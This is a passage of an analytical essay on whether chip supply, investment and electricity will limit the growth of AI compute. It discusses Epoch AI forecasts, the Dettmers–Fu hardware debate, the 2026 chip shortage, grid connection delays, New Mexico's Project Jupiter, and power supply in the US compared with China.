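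Packaging was the first bottleneck. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. As that shortage eased, memory became the bottleneck, partly because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than double the H200's 141. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). All three HBM manufacturers are effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and equipment. US export controls have eased the shortage for American companies by closing off the Chinese market. Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone.

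The next bottleneck will probably be advanced logic chips, since Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips need TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process. Each of these bottlenecks takes a year or more to clear, and clearing one exposes another, so they slow growth without setting a fixed limit on it.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. A tenfold increase took about 15 months at the 2023 rate and takes two and a half years at the present one. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and sales may have dipped only because buyers were between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

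### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Electricity, many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
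| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Latency limits training because some steps have to happen one after another. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, adjusts the parameters, and only then starts the next batch. Extra chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch improves the model hardly any more than a smaller one. A bigger model needs more batches, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips there are.

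Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected electricity to be the first limit on larger runs and chips the second.

The study's central estimate for chips was the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run, which still looks attainable despite slower growth in sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million. Four more years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would raise that to almost 600 million. The run would then need about a sixth of the world's AI chips, which is within the 10 to 40 percent that the study assumed one developer could obtain.

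But the study was about what would be technically feasible. Training at that scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not try to predict whether anyone would invest that much.

### Building time and investors

In a later article on investment, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build.

| What a company has to do | Its investment in compute | Typical wait |
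|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The article assumes that investors won't pay for everything in advance, because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the company is selling the resulting model, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next step. A longer wait therefore delays the next investment and slows growth. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing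 about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits moved the projected date to around 2035.

The article also gives reasons for doubt. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Investors might learn to judge a model from tests before it earns anything, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large, but was confident there would be one.

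Growth in computing power has not yet slowed at the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 spending on compute was still growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI). However, part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. Once these companies hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

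Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so the value of the chips on order is much smaller. But companies that sign 30-year leases are committing money before they see what their last model earned.

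Money could still become the tightest limit. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they now spend more than their businesses bring in. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Their 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*. If spending grew at that rate for three more years, it would reach $4.3 trillion in 2029 alone, more than all of today's commitments. The companies could hardly pay for that unless AI revenue grew about as fast. The limit therefore depends on what AI can do, because a model that could replace a large part of office work would earn enough to pay for many more chips.

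### Dettmers's physical argument

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the chips themselves are the obstacle to general AI. He developed widely used methods for running models with less precise numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who expect general AI treat computation as an abstract idea rather than a physical process.

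A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors help a lot with the multiplication but less with the fetching, because the numbers still have to travel, and a larger memory means a longer trip. In a simplified example from Dettmers's *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023), a chip multiplies two 32-by-32 tables of numbers. Fetching the numbers from main memory takes about 200 clock cycles, moving them from a small nearby memory to the multiplying units takes 34, and multiplying them takes 1, so an infinitely fast multiplying unit would save only 1 cycle out of about 235.

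Real programs waste less time than this, because a chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, and with large tables it can use each number many times. Still, Dettmers put the utilization of the multiplying units at 45 to 65 percent for a model the size of GPT-3. The computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that doing many things at once can hide the delay before data arrive, but cannot get around a limit on how much data the memory delivers per second. This is why memory now makes up most of what chip designers spend on components. Epoch AI estimates that its share rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

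Dettmers then argues that the gains in chips are almost exhausted. In his view, graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later improvements came from features that designers can add only once, such as specialized multiplying units, HBM, and shorter numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. A 4-bit number can be halved in length only twice more before it is a single bit. Dettmers's research on number formats suggests that any further change will improve one kind of efficiency but worsen another. He also expected that improvements in how companies connect chips within racks and data centers would run out in 2026 or 2027.

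His last premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Physicists, for example, have needed ever more expensive particle colliders to test their theories. Scaling laws show the same pattern in AI, where each equal gain takes another tenfold increase in compute. While chips were rapidly getting better, companies could buy each tenfold increase for roughly the same money as the last. Without better chips, each one costs several times more than the last. Dettmers concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He thinks a superintelligent AI would face the same rising costs when it tried to improve itself, and could do little to speed up the development and testing of new memory.

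He also defines AGI to include physical work, which makes his title easier to defend. He expects robots to have a limited impact because data about the physical world are expensive to collect, factories already have specialized machines, and many remaining jobs, such as unloading a dishwasher, are not worth automating. A model that did all the world's office work would not meet his definition, so his prediction is less opposed to AI companies' forecasts than it sounds. He expects AI to be used everywhere eventually, as computers are.

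### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and Together AI, answered a week later. Fu specializes in kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. According to Together AI's summary, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he argues that existing chips are badly underused. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' top speed, and inference often reaches less than 10 percent.

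Meta's announcement of Llama 4, quoted by the forum writer Vladimir Nesov, provides a check on the first figure. Meta trained the largest version on 32,000 chips with 8-bit numbers and got 390 trillion operations per second from each chip. If they were H100s, whose 8-bit peak is about 2,000 trillion, utilization was 20 percent. For Llama 3.1, Meta had used 16-bit numbers and got about 400 trillion operations per second from each H100, or 40 percent of the 16-bit peak of about 1,000 trillion. Meta therefore got about the same speed from each chip after switching to 8-bit numbers, even though the peak had doubled.

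The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in design, but it partly supports both Fu and Dettmers. Fu can argue that there was an unused factor of five in a chip that Dettmers considers nearly perfected. The comparison also fits Dettmers's argument that extra calculating speed is useless when the data do not arrive in time.

Software can recover some of the loss. If Meta got its utilization back to 40 percent, its training compute would double, which is equal to six months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate. Even perfect utilization, which nobody reaches, would equal about 14 months of growth. So for training, Fu has found another gain that companies can make only once, and it would postpone Dettmers's limit but not remove it.

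Inference has more room for improvement. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, but a single fetch can serve a hundred users if the chip writes for all of them at once. Better kernels also help. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that programmers made a DeepSeek model run about 110 times as fast on one of AMD's chips within 26 days. The first version was very slow, at 20 tokens per second per chip, so the gain mostly shows how poor new software can be. Still, a company that stopped at that version would have needed about 110 times as many chips to do the same work.

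Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Those in use in December 2025 were trained on older chips, and the new clusters of more than 100,000 chips had hardly contributed yet. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra on such a cluster. The two men discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). They agreed that much depends on how widely and how well people use AI. Both recommended using agents, and Fu said agents could already help write kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming.

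### Dettmers's forecast after a year

The first of Dettmers's two years is almost over, and AI has not reached the plateau that he thought Google's Gemini might signal in 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year, from about 137 in September 2024 to GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September 2026 (Epoch AI). Compute has also kept growing, so scaling has not stopped, though Dettmers allowed for a second year.

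Dettmers's claim about the chips themselves has held up better. Between 2024 and 2025, the four large designers' spending on chip components rose about 2.4-fold, from $22 billion to $52 billion. The computing power of the chips sold has been growing only slightly faster, at 2.5-fold a year, so most of the growth came from spending more, as he would expect. Chips may have improved more than this comparison suggests, because some of the money bought extra memory, which makes a chip faster in practice without raising its peak speed, and the shortage may have raised prices. Rubin will be a better test. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* supports Dettmers over the longer run. It modeled 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further.

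The rule that linear progress needs exponential resources is harder to test, because the same models can appear to improve linearly or exponentially depending on the scale, and neither scale is obviously the correct one. The index score has risen by the same amount each year while compute has multiplied, which fits the rule. But METR's time horizon has multiplied over the same period.

Limits on hardware can be real without stopping progress in AI. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected that the growth of training compute would become unsustainable in December 2025, or a year later if there were ten times as many chips to train on. Since a tenfold supply would add only a year, the projection implies that compute would grow about tenfold a year. That rate was indeed unsustainable, but AI kept improving while training compute grew four- or fivefold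 a year instead.

### The shortage of spring 2026

In spring 2026 there were not enough chips to meet the demand for AI. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to an April Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20 percent and was asking smaller customers to sign up for three years instead of one.

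The cause was a surge in the use of agents, which work through long tasks and write far more tokens than a chatbot does. Business customers' use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. This use grew 2.5-fold in about half a year, while chip sales take a year to grow that much.

AI companies dealt with the shortage by rationing. Anthropic limited how much its customers could use at peak hours, and its service for programmers was down for almost 23 hours over 90 days, or available 98.95 percent of the time. A typical software company promises no more than about 13 minutes of outages in that time. Some business customers moved to other companies' models. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora, partly to free chips for programming and business products. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said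 the company could not just install more chips because data centers take too long to build and customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

This episode is the best evidence for the contrary view, because a shortage of chips did limit how much people could use AI. But companies gave up their least valuable uses first, and Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. The shortage delayed video generation, but programming agents spread as fast as the companies could manage, which gave society little extra time to adapt to them. The shortage also did not stop developers from training better models, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September.

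### Why scarce chips do not cap ability

The compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, so a limit on chips would not be a limit on ability. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

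*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year for the leading models. An earlier study by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits, and developers may tune a small model to match a large one's score on a particular test without making it as useful. But even a fivefold annual fall is twice as fast as the growth in chip sales.

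However, the newest abilities are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. A chip shortage therefore restricts an ability most when it is new, and the restriction weakens within a year or two. This delay helps limit harms from widespread use, but does little against a thief who has a few copies of a model.

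Training has also become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If the compute used in the largest runs also grows fourfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to using 24 times more compute each year with unchanged methods. If the supply of chips stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, the annual gain would still be sixfold. Progress equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute would then take about 15 months instead of 9.

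Dettmers himself has written that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached the frontier with few resources, and that he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 to one of Anthropic's models for programming. He warned that American companies' expensive hardware could lose its value as a result. But if a company with few chips can come close to the best models, a shortage of chips must hold back AI's abilities less than he supposes. The 15-month figure is still probably too optimistic if chip supply stops growing, because developers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also use chips.

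## Limits set by electricity

A company that has bought its chips still needs electricity to run them, and in parts of the United States connecting a data center to a power supply takes years longer than constructing it, though the world is not running out of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that data centers used 447 of those, or 1.6 percent, and expects them to use 565 in 2026. That increase is about a ninth of the growth in world consumption that the IEA forecasts for the year.

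The shortage is of firm power, which a supplier can promise at a particular place, from a particular date, for every hour of the year. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School draws this distinction in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to almost 30 in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Power at 1 p.m. there used to be worth 93 percent as much as power in the most expensive hour of the day, and is now worth 39 percent. A data center that runs around the clock can therefore buy cheap electricity at midday and still have trouble getting enough in the evening. The midday surplus is also useless to a data center in Virginia, because no power line with enough spare capacity connects the two states.

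American utilities are out of practice at expanding. US electricity demand grew by only 0.13 percent a year from 2010 to 2021 (Webster and Willey, 2026, *Powering AI*), and more than half of the country's distribution transformers are over 33 years old.

### From a planned site to a running one

A data center developer that wants grid power first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers then do a grid study, simulating the network at its busiest hour with the data center drawing all the power the developer requested. If a line or transformer would overload, someone has to upgrade it before the data center can connect. That might mean one new transformer at a substation, or a high-voltage line across several counties. If the region also doesn't have enough power plants, a company has to build one, and the plant needs its own grid study and connection.

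The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the total wait for electricity "speed-to-power". According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, developers care about it far more than about the price of power or access to land. The wait depends partly on what has to be built. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* predicts that gas turbines and engines will dominate for the next two to five years, because nuclear plants and new transmission lines take longer. Transformers are also slow to arrive, according to da Costa's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Face Delays or Cancellations*. Constructing the data center itself is one of the quicker parts, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

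| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid study and connection for a data center in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
| Grid study and connection for a new power plant | 55 months (median in 2023) | Works in Progress |
| New transmission line or nuclear plant | 5–10 years | National Center for Energy Analytics |
| Gas turbines and engines | 2–5 years | National Center for Energy Analytics |
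| Transformers | 12–20 months | da Costa |
| Building the data center, once it has permits | 18–24 months | Goldman Sachs |

Permits have no typical timeline, because the time they take depends on the state and on how strongly neighbors oppose the project. Developers can do several of these steps at once, so the total wait is closer to the length of the longest step than to the sum of them all. A company that started work in Northern Virginia in January 2027 could finish its building by the end of 2028 and then wait until 2034 to switch it on.

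The wait for a grid connection has grown because so many developers are requesting one. The median wait for a power plant was under 20 months in 2005. Dominion Energy, which serves Northern Virginia, has 70 gigawatts of connection requests from data centers, three times as much as in early 2025, according to S&P Global's *AI won’t solve its own energy problem* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that all the data centers in the United States drew less than half that much power in 2025.

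Most of these requests will not lead to a project. McKinsey's *Powering AI* calculates that requests across the country add up to nine times the demand it expects in 2030. Developers apply in several places and build wherever they get power first, and some apply only to sell their place in line. The queue is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity AI will need, but it still delays real projects because utilities have to study the other requests too.

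### What one gigawatt can run

Suppose a data center draws one gigawatt in total. Goldman Sachs assumes that a data center draws 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, with the rest going to cooling and other overhead, so the computers would get 833 megawatts. It also assumes 3,000 watts for each of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, so the site could run about 278,000 of them.

The computing power of those chips can be estimated by scaling down the projection for a larger site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that a campus with 1,750 megawatts for its computers will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s. At the same ratio, 833 megawatts would run the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s, so each Rubin chip would have the computing power of almost nine H100s.

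If the site used its chips as well as Meta did for Llama 3.1, it would get about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second from each H100 equivalent. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a training run of that length would yield

2.4 million × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 million ≈ 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

That is about 200 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1. It is also about 80 times the compute used for recent leading models, which Ostrovsky (2026) gives as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Epoch AI considered a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP feasible by 2030, which would need about 24 such sites for 100 days.

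If chips did twice as much work for the same electricity, the site could produce 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days, or finish the original run in 50. The 2030 run would need 12 gigawatts instead of 24. The site would hold the same number of chips if each became twice as fast, or twice as many if each drew half the power. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a doubling takes about two years. Better cooling can add much less, because even eliminating all overhead would give the computers only a fifth more power.

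A company that cannot get more electricity can therefore get more compute by replacing its old chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity, and customers had received the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s. That comes to half a million H100s per gigawatt, about a fifth of what the Rubin site would have. Replacing chips requires no new power line, although it is expensive and the new chips are scarce for the reasons given earlier.

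However, better efficiency does not usually reduce total electricity demand. Google's Gemini models used 33 times less energy per text prompt in May 2025 than a year earlier, but data centers still used more electricity because people gave AI more work to do.

### How much electricity AI will use

Forecasts of AI's electricity use are hard to compare, because some cover all data centers and others only AI, and some measure energy over a year and others power at a given moment. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* counts all data centers worldwide, including those that store photographs or run company payrolls. In its base case, they use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 percent of the world's electricity. Gartner forecasts over 1,200 terawatt-hours for the same year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026).

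The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for utilities, has published two kinds of estimate for the United States. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, covers only AI, both training and inference. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) covers every data center.

| Source | What it counts | Recent figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Energy, all data centers worldwide | – | 945 TWh in 2030 |
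| Gartner | Energy, all data centers worldwide | 447 TWh in 2025 | Over 1,200 TWh in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | Power, all US data centers | 31 GW in 2025 | 66 GW in 2027 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Power, US AI only | 5 GW in 2025 | Over 50 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI | Share of US electricity, all data centers | 4–5% today | 9–17% in 2030 |

The IEA's newest figures hardly change its forecast. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while world demand rose by 3 percent. The agency still expects their use to double by 2030, and that of AI-focused data centers to triple. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (June 2026) attributes the nearly unchanged outlook, despite the boom, to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains that limit near-term growth. The forecast therefore already includes a shortage,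 and companies may want more electricity than it projects. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, demand could be higher after 2030 if investment relieves the bottlenecks.

Other forecasts have gone up. EPRI's new range for 2030 is 60 percent higher than its earlier one. The figure of 5 gigawatts for American AI in 2025 also looks too low, because Epoch AI later put the world's AI capacity at 30 gigawatts by the end of that year, and Ostrovsky writes that a large share of AI's power demand is in the United States. Ostrovsky thinks that if the trend continues, American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, twice what EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in August 2025. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

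Even figures for the past can differ by a factor of two. Goldman Sachs estimates that American data centers drew 31 gigawatts in 2025, while 451 Research counted 64 gigawatts of grid power supplied to them, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The larger figure includes cryptocurrency mining, and Goldman Sachs assumes that data centers use only 70 percent of their capacity on average. The choice of unit also matters. Gartner expects data centers to need 132 gigawatts in 2026 but to use 565 terawatt-hours, about half of the more than 1,150 they would use if they drew 132 gigawatts all year. Gigawatts are the better guide to the bottleneck because they measure the capacity that must be built and connected to meet peak demand.

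Individual sites have still grown quickly. The largest in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each year would explain almost exactly that difference. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

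### Delayed projects in 2026

Goldman Sachs expects about 60 percent of the American data center capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about half of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. In the past, 72 percent of data centers due within a year opened on schedule. Shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay.

Worldwide figures are similar. Latitude Media (2026) reports that the data company Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due in 2026 to be late. Developers planned at least 16 gigawatts for the year but had only 5 under construction, and a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed where their electricity would come from. Because data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, a project that had not broken ground by February could hardly open by December (Axios, *Global AI data center boom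 hits delays*, 2026). In the United States, developers added 25 gigawatts of future projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to a Wood Mackenzie report described by Munis (2026).

Construction was speeding up even as it fell further behind schedule. The half of planned capacity that was delayed could still be built later, and the plans were very large to begin with. After allowing for delays, Goldman Sachs still expected the United States to add nearly 14 gigawatts in 2026, compared with 8.5 in 2025 and 6.4 in 2024.

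Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico, is a more serious case. Oracle will own the chips there, and OpenAI will use them. The developers decided to generate up to 2.45 gigawatts on the site rather than wait for the grid. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, they first planned to use turbines and diesel generators but later replaced them with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it.

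In October 2026, more than 4,000 workers had nearly finished Project Jupiter's buildings, but nobody had started on the power plant, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Reporters on a tour saw an empty lot and a truck carrying a sample of the equipment. Oracle estimates that the plant needs 7,000 fuel cells. The 17-mile pipeline that would supply its gas had been delayed from August 2026 to February 2027, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). New Mexico had refused to let the pipeline cross state land and then asked for a new federal review.

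The fuel cells also need an air quality permit. The state scheduled a public hearing for September, then moved it to December. In between, the state's supreme court stopped the process for almost a month after environmental groups complained that it was unfair. New modeling that the state had requested doubled the estimated pollutant concentrations. In October Oracle changed the design, which it said would cut emissions by about 35 percent, but the state then had to review the change. In early November the state and the developers asked to cancel the December hearing, and the state could not say how long its review would take, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

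Local opposition has grown along with the delays. WNYC's *Worries over water* reports that county commissioners had approved the project four to one, over the objections of residents who wanted more time to ask about water and jobs. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (2026), Julia Robin, who works on infrastructure planning at Oracle, acknowledged the complaint that the company's story keeps changing. Deb Haaland, the governor-elect, has said she will pause large data center projects on her first day in office so that the legislature can write rules for them.

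The campus is due to open in 2028 and may still open on time. But Oracle has given the campus's developer a force majeure notice, which would let Oracle suspend some payments if events outside its control delay the opening. Oracle evidently considers a delay likely enough to prepare for.

### Whether companies can buy their way out

Four researchers at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes the same case in more detail. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably pay whatever it takes to get power.

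Under Goldman Sachs's assumptions, new power plants make up only about 6 percent of the cost of the one-gigawatt site. The plants cost $2.5 billion, at $2,500 per kilowatt. The 278,000 Rubin chips cost about $22 billion, at $80,500 each including the rest of the server, and the data center costs another $15 billion, at $15 million per megawatt.

The electricity bill is also modest. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Americans pay on average, using a gigawatt around the clock costs about $1.3 billion a year. If the chips last five years, they lose about $4.5 billion in value each year whether or not they run. Paying double for electricity for a year would cost about as much as leaving the chips idle for three and a half months. This explains why xAI rented mobile gas generators for Colossus, its data center in Memphis, instead of waiting for the grid. The generators helped it open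 the site, with 140 megawatts, in 122 days.

On-site gas is the most common way around the grid. It moves the bottleneck to turbines and fuel cells, and Bloom's factories could make only one gigawatt of fuel cells a year in early 2026. Project Jupiter alone would take two and a half years of that output, or 15 months if Bloom reaches the two gigawatts it plans for the end of 2026. On-site gas also needs approval from local regulators. In Memphis, xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods. New Mexico is trying to prevent similar pollution before Jupiter's plant opens. The 122 days in Memphis show how fast a company can build when it deals with objections afterward, though at about a seventeenth of the size of Jupiter's plant.

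Solar panels with batteries are quick to install because factories mass-produce them. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* reports that Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, considers them the only way to meet the country's goals for growth. But most batteries run down after a few hours. A one-gigawatt site would need 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night, three and a half times what a four-hour, one-gigawatt battery can hold. It would need far more to get through a few cloudy days. Solar with batteries is therefore more useful for reducing how much gas a site burns than for replacing the gas plant.

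Flexible demand is cheaper than either. Grids have to be large enough for the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. If data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, all of it during peak hours, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts without new power plants. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025) estimates the potential at 76 to 126 gigawatts, depending on how much large users are willing to cut. A 0.25 percent cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, which would cost the one-gigawatt site only about $11 million in idle chips.

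Even at that price, companies are not already cutting their power use when the grid is under stress, partly because a sudden stop can disrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips in step. Nvidia has shown a system that reduces a data center's power by 25 percent at such times without interrupting critical work. The rules are the other obstacle. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that grid studies assume every user draws full power at once, and that no framework rewards large users for cutting back when power is scarce. A developer that promised to be flexible might therefore wait as long as everyone else. The national figure is also a poor guide to any one place, because a line into Northern Virginia can be full while the country as a whole has capacity to spare.

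Companies can also build abroad. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, in 2024 the data center company Scala proposed a five-gigawatt campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States could not power, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. But the war with Iran has since made building in the Gulf riskier, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Companies could also spread a training run over many sites, since even the largest American power plant can generate only about 7 gigawatts, less than a leading run might need by 2030. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could be divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each drawing on its local grid.

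Ostrovsky's case is convincing for the next few years. Power at the largest sites has doubled every ten months, which would not have happened if electricity were a hard limit. CSIS is right that companies have at times had chips they could not plug in, but this delayed particular projects by months and did not stop overall growth. Spending more does not remove every obstacle, though, since Oracle can afford the fuel cells it wants but still has no permit.

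Electricity may be harder to supply in the 2030s. Kirsten Horton, who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, calculates in *AI is going to run out of power* (2026) that if American AI's power demand grows from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030 and keeps up that pace, it will reach 500 by 2035. Drawing that much continuously would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, more than all American customers buy now. Tenfold growth every five years is an extrapolation, and demand could easily fall short. But nuclear plants and transmission lines take five to ten years, so anyone who wants them in 2035 has to start soon, before knowing whether the demand will be there. Gas turbines and flexible data centers can cover a shortage of tens of gigawatts much more easily than one of hundreds.

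### The United States and China

China has far less trouble supplying the power. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there seemed to consider electricity for data centers a "solved problem". China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar that year, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

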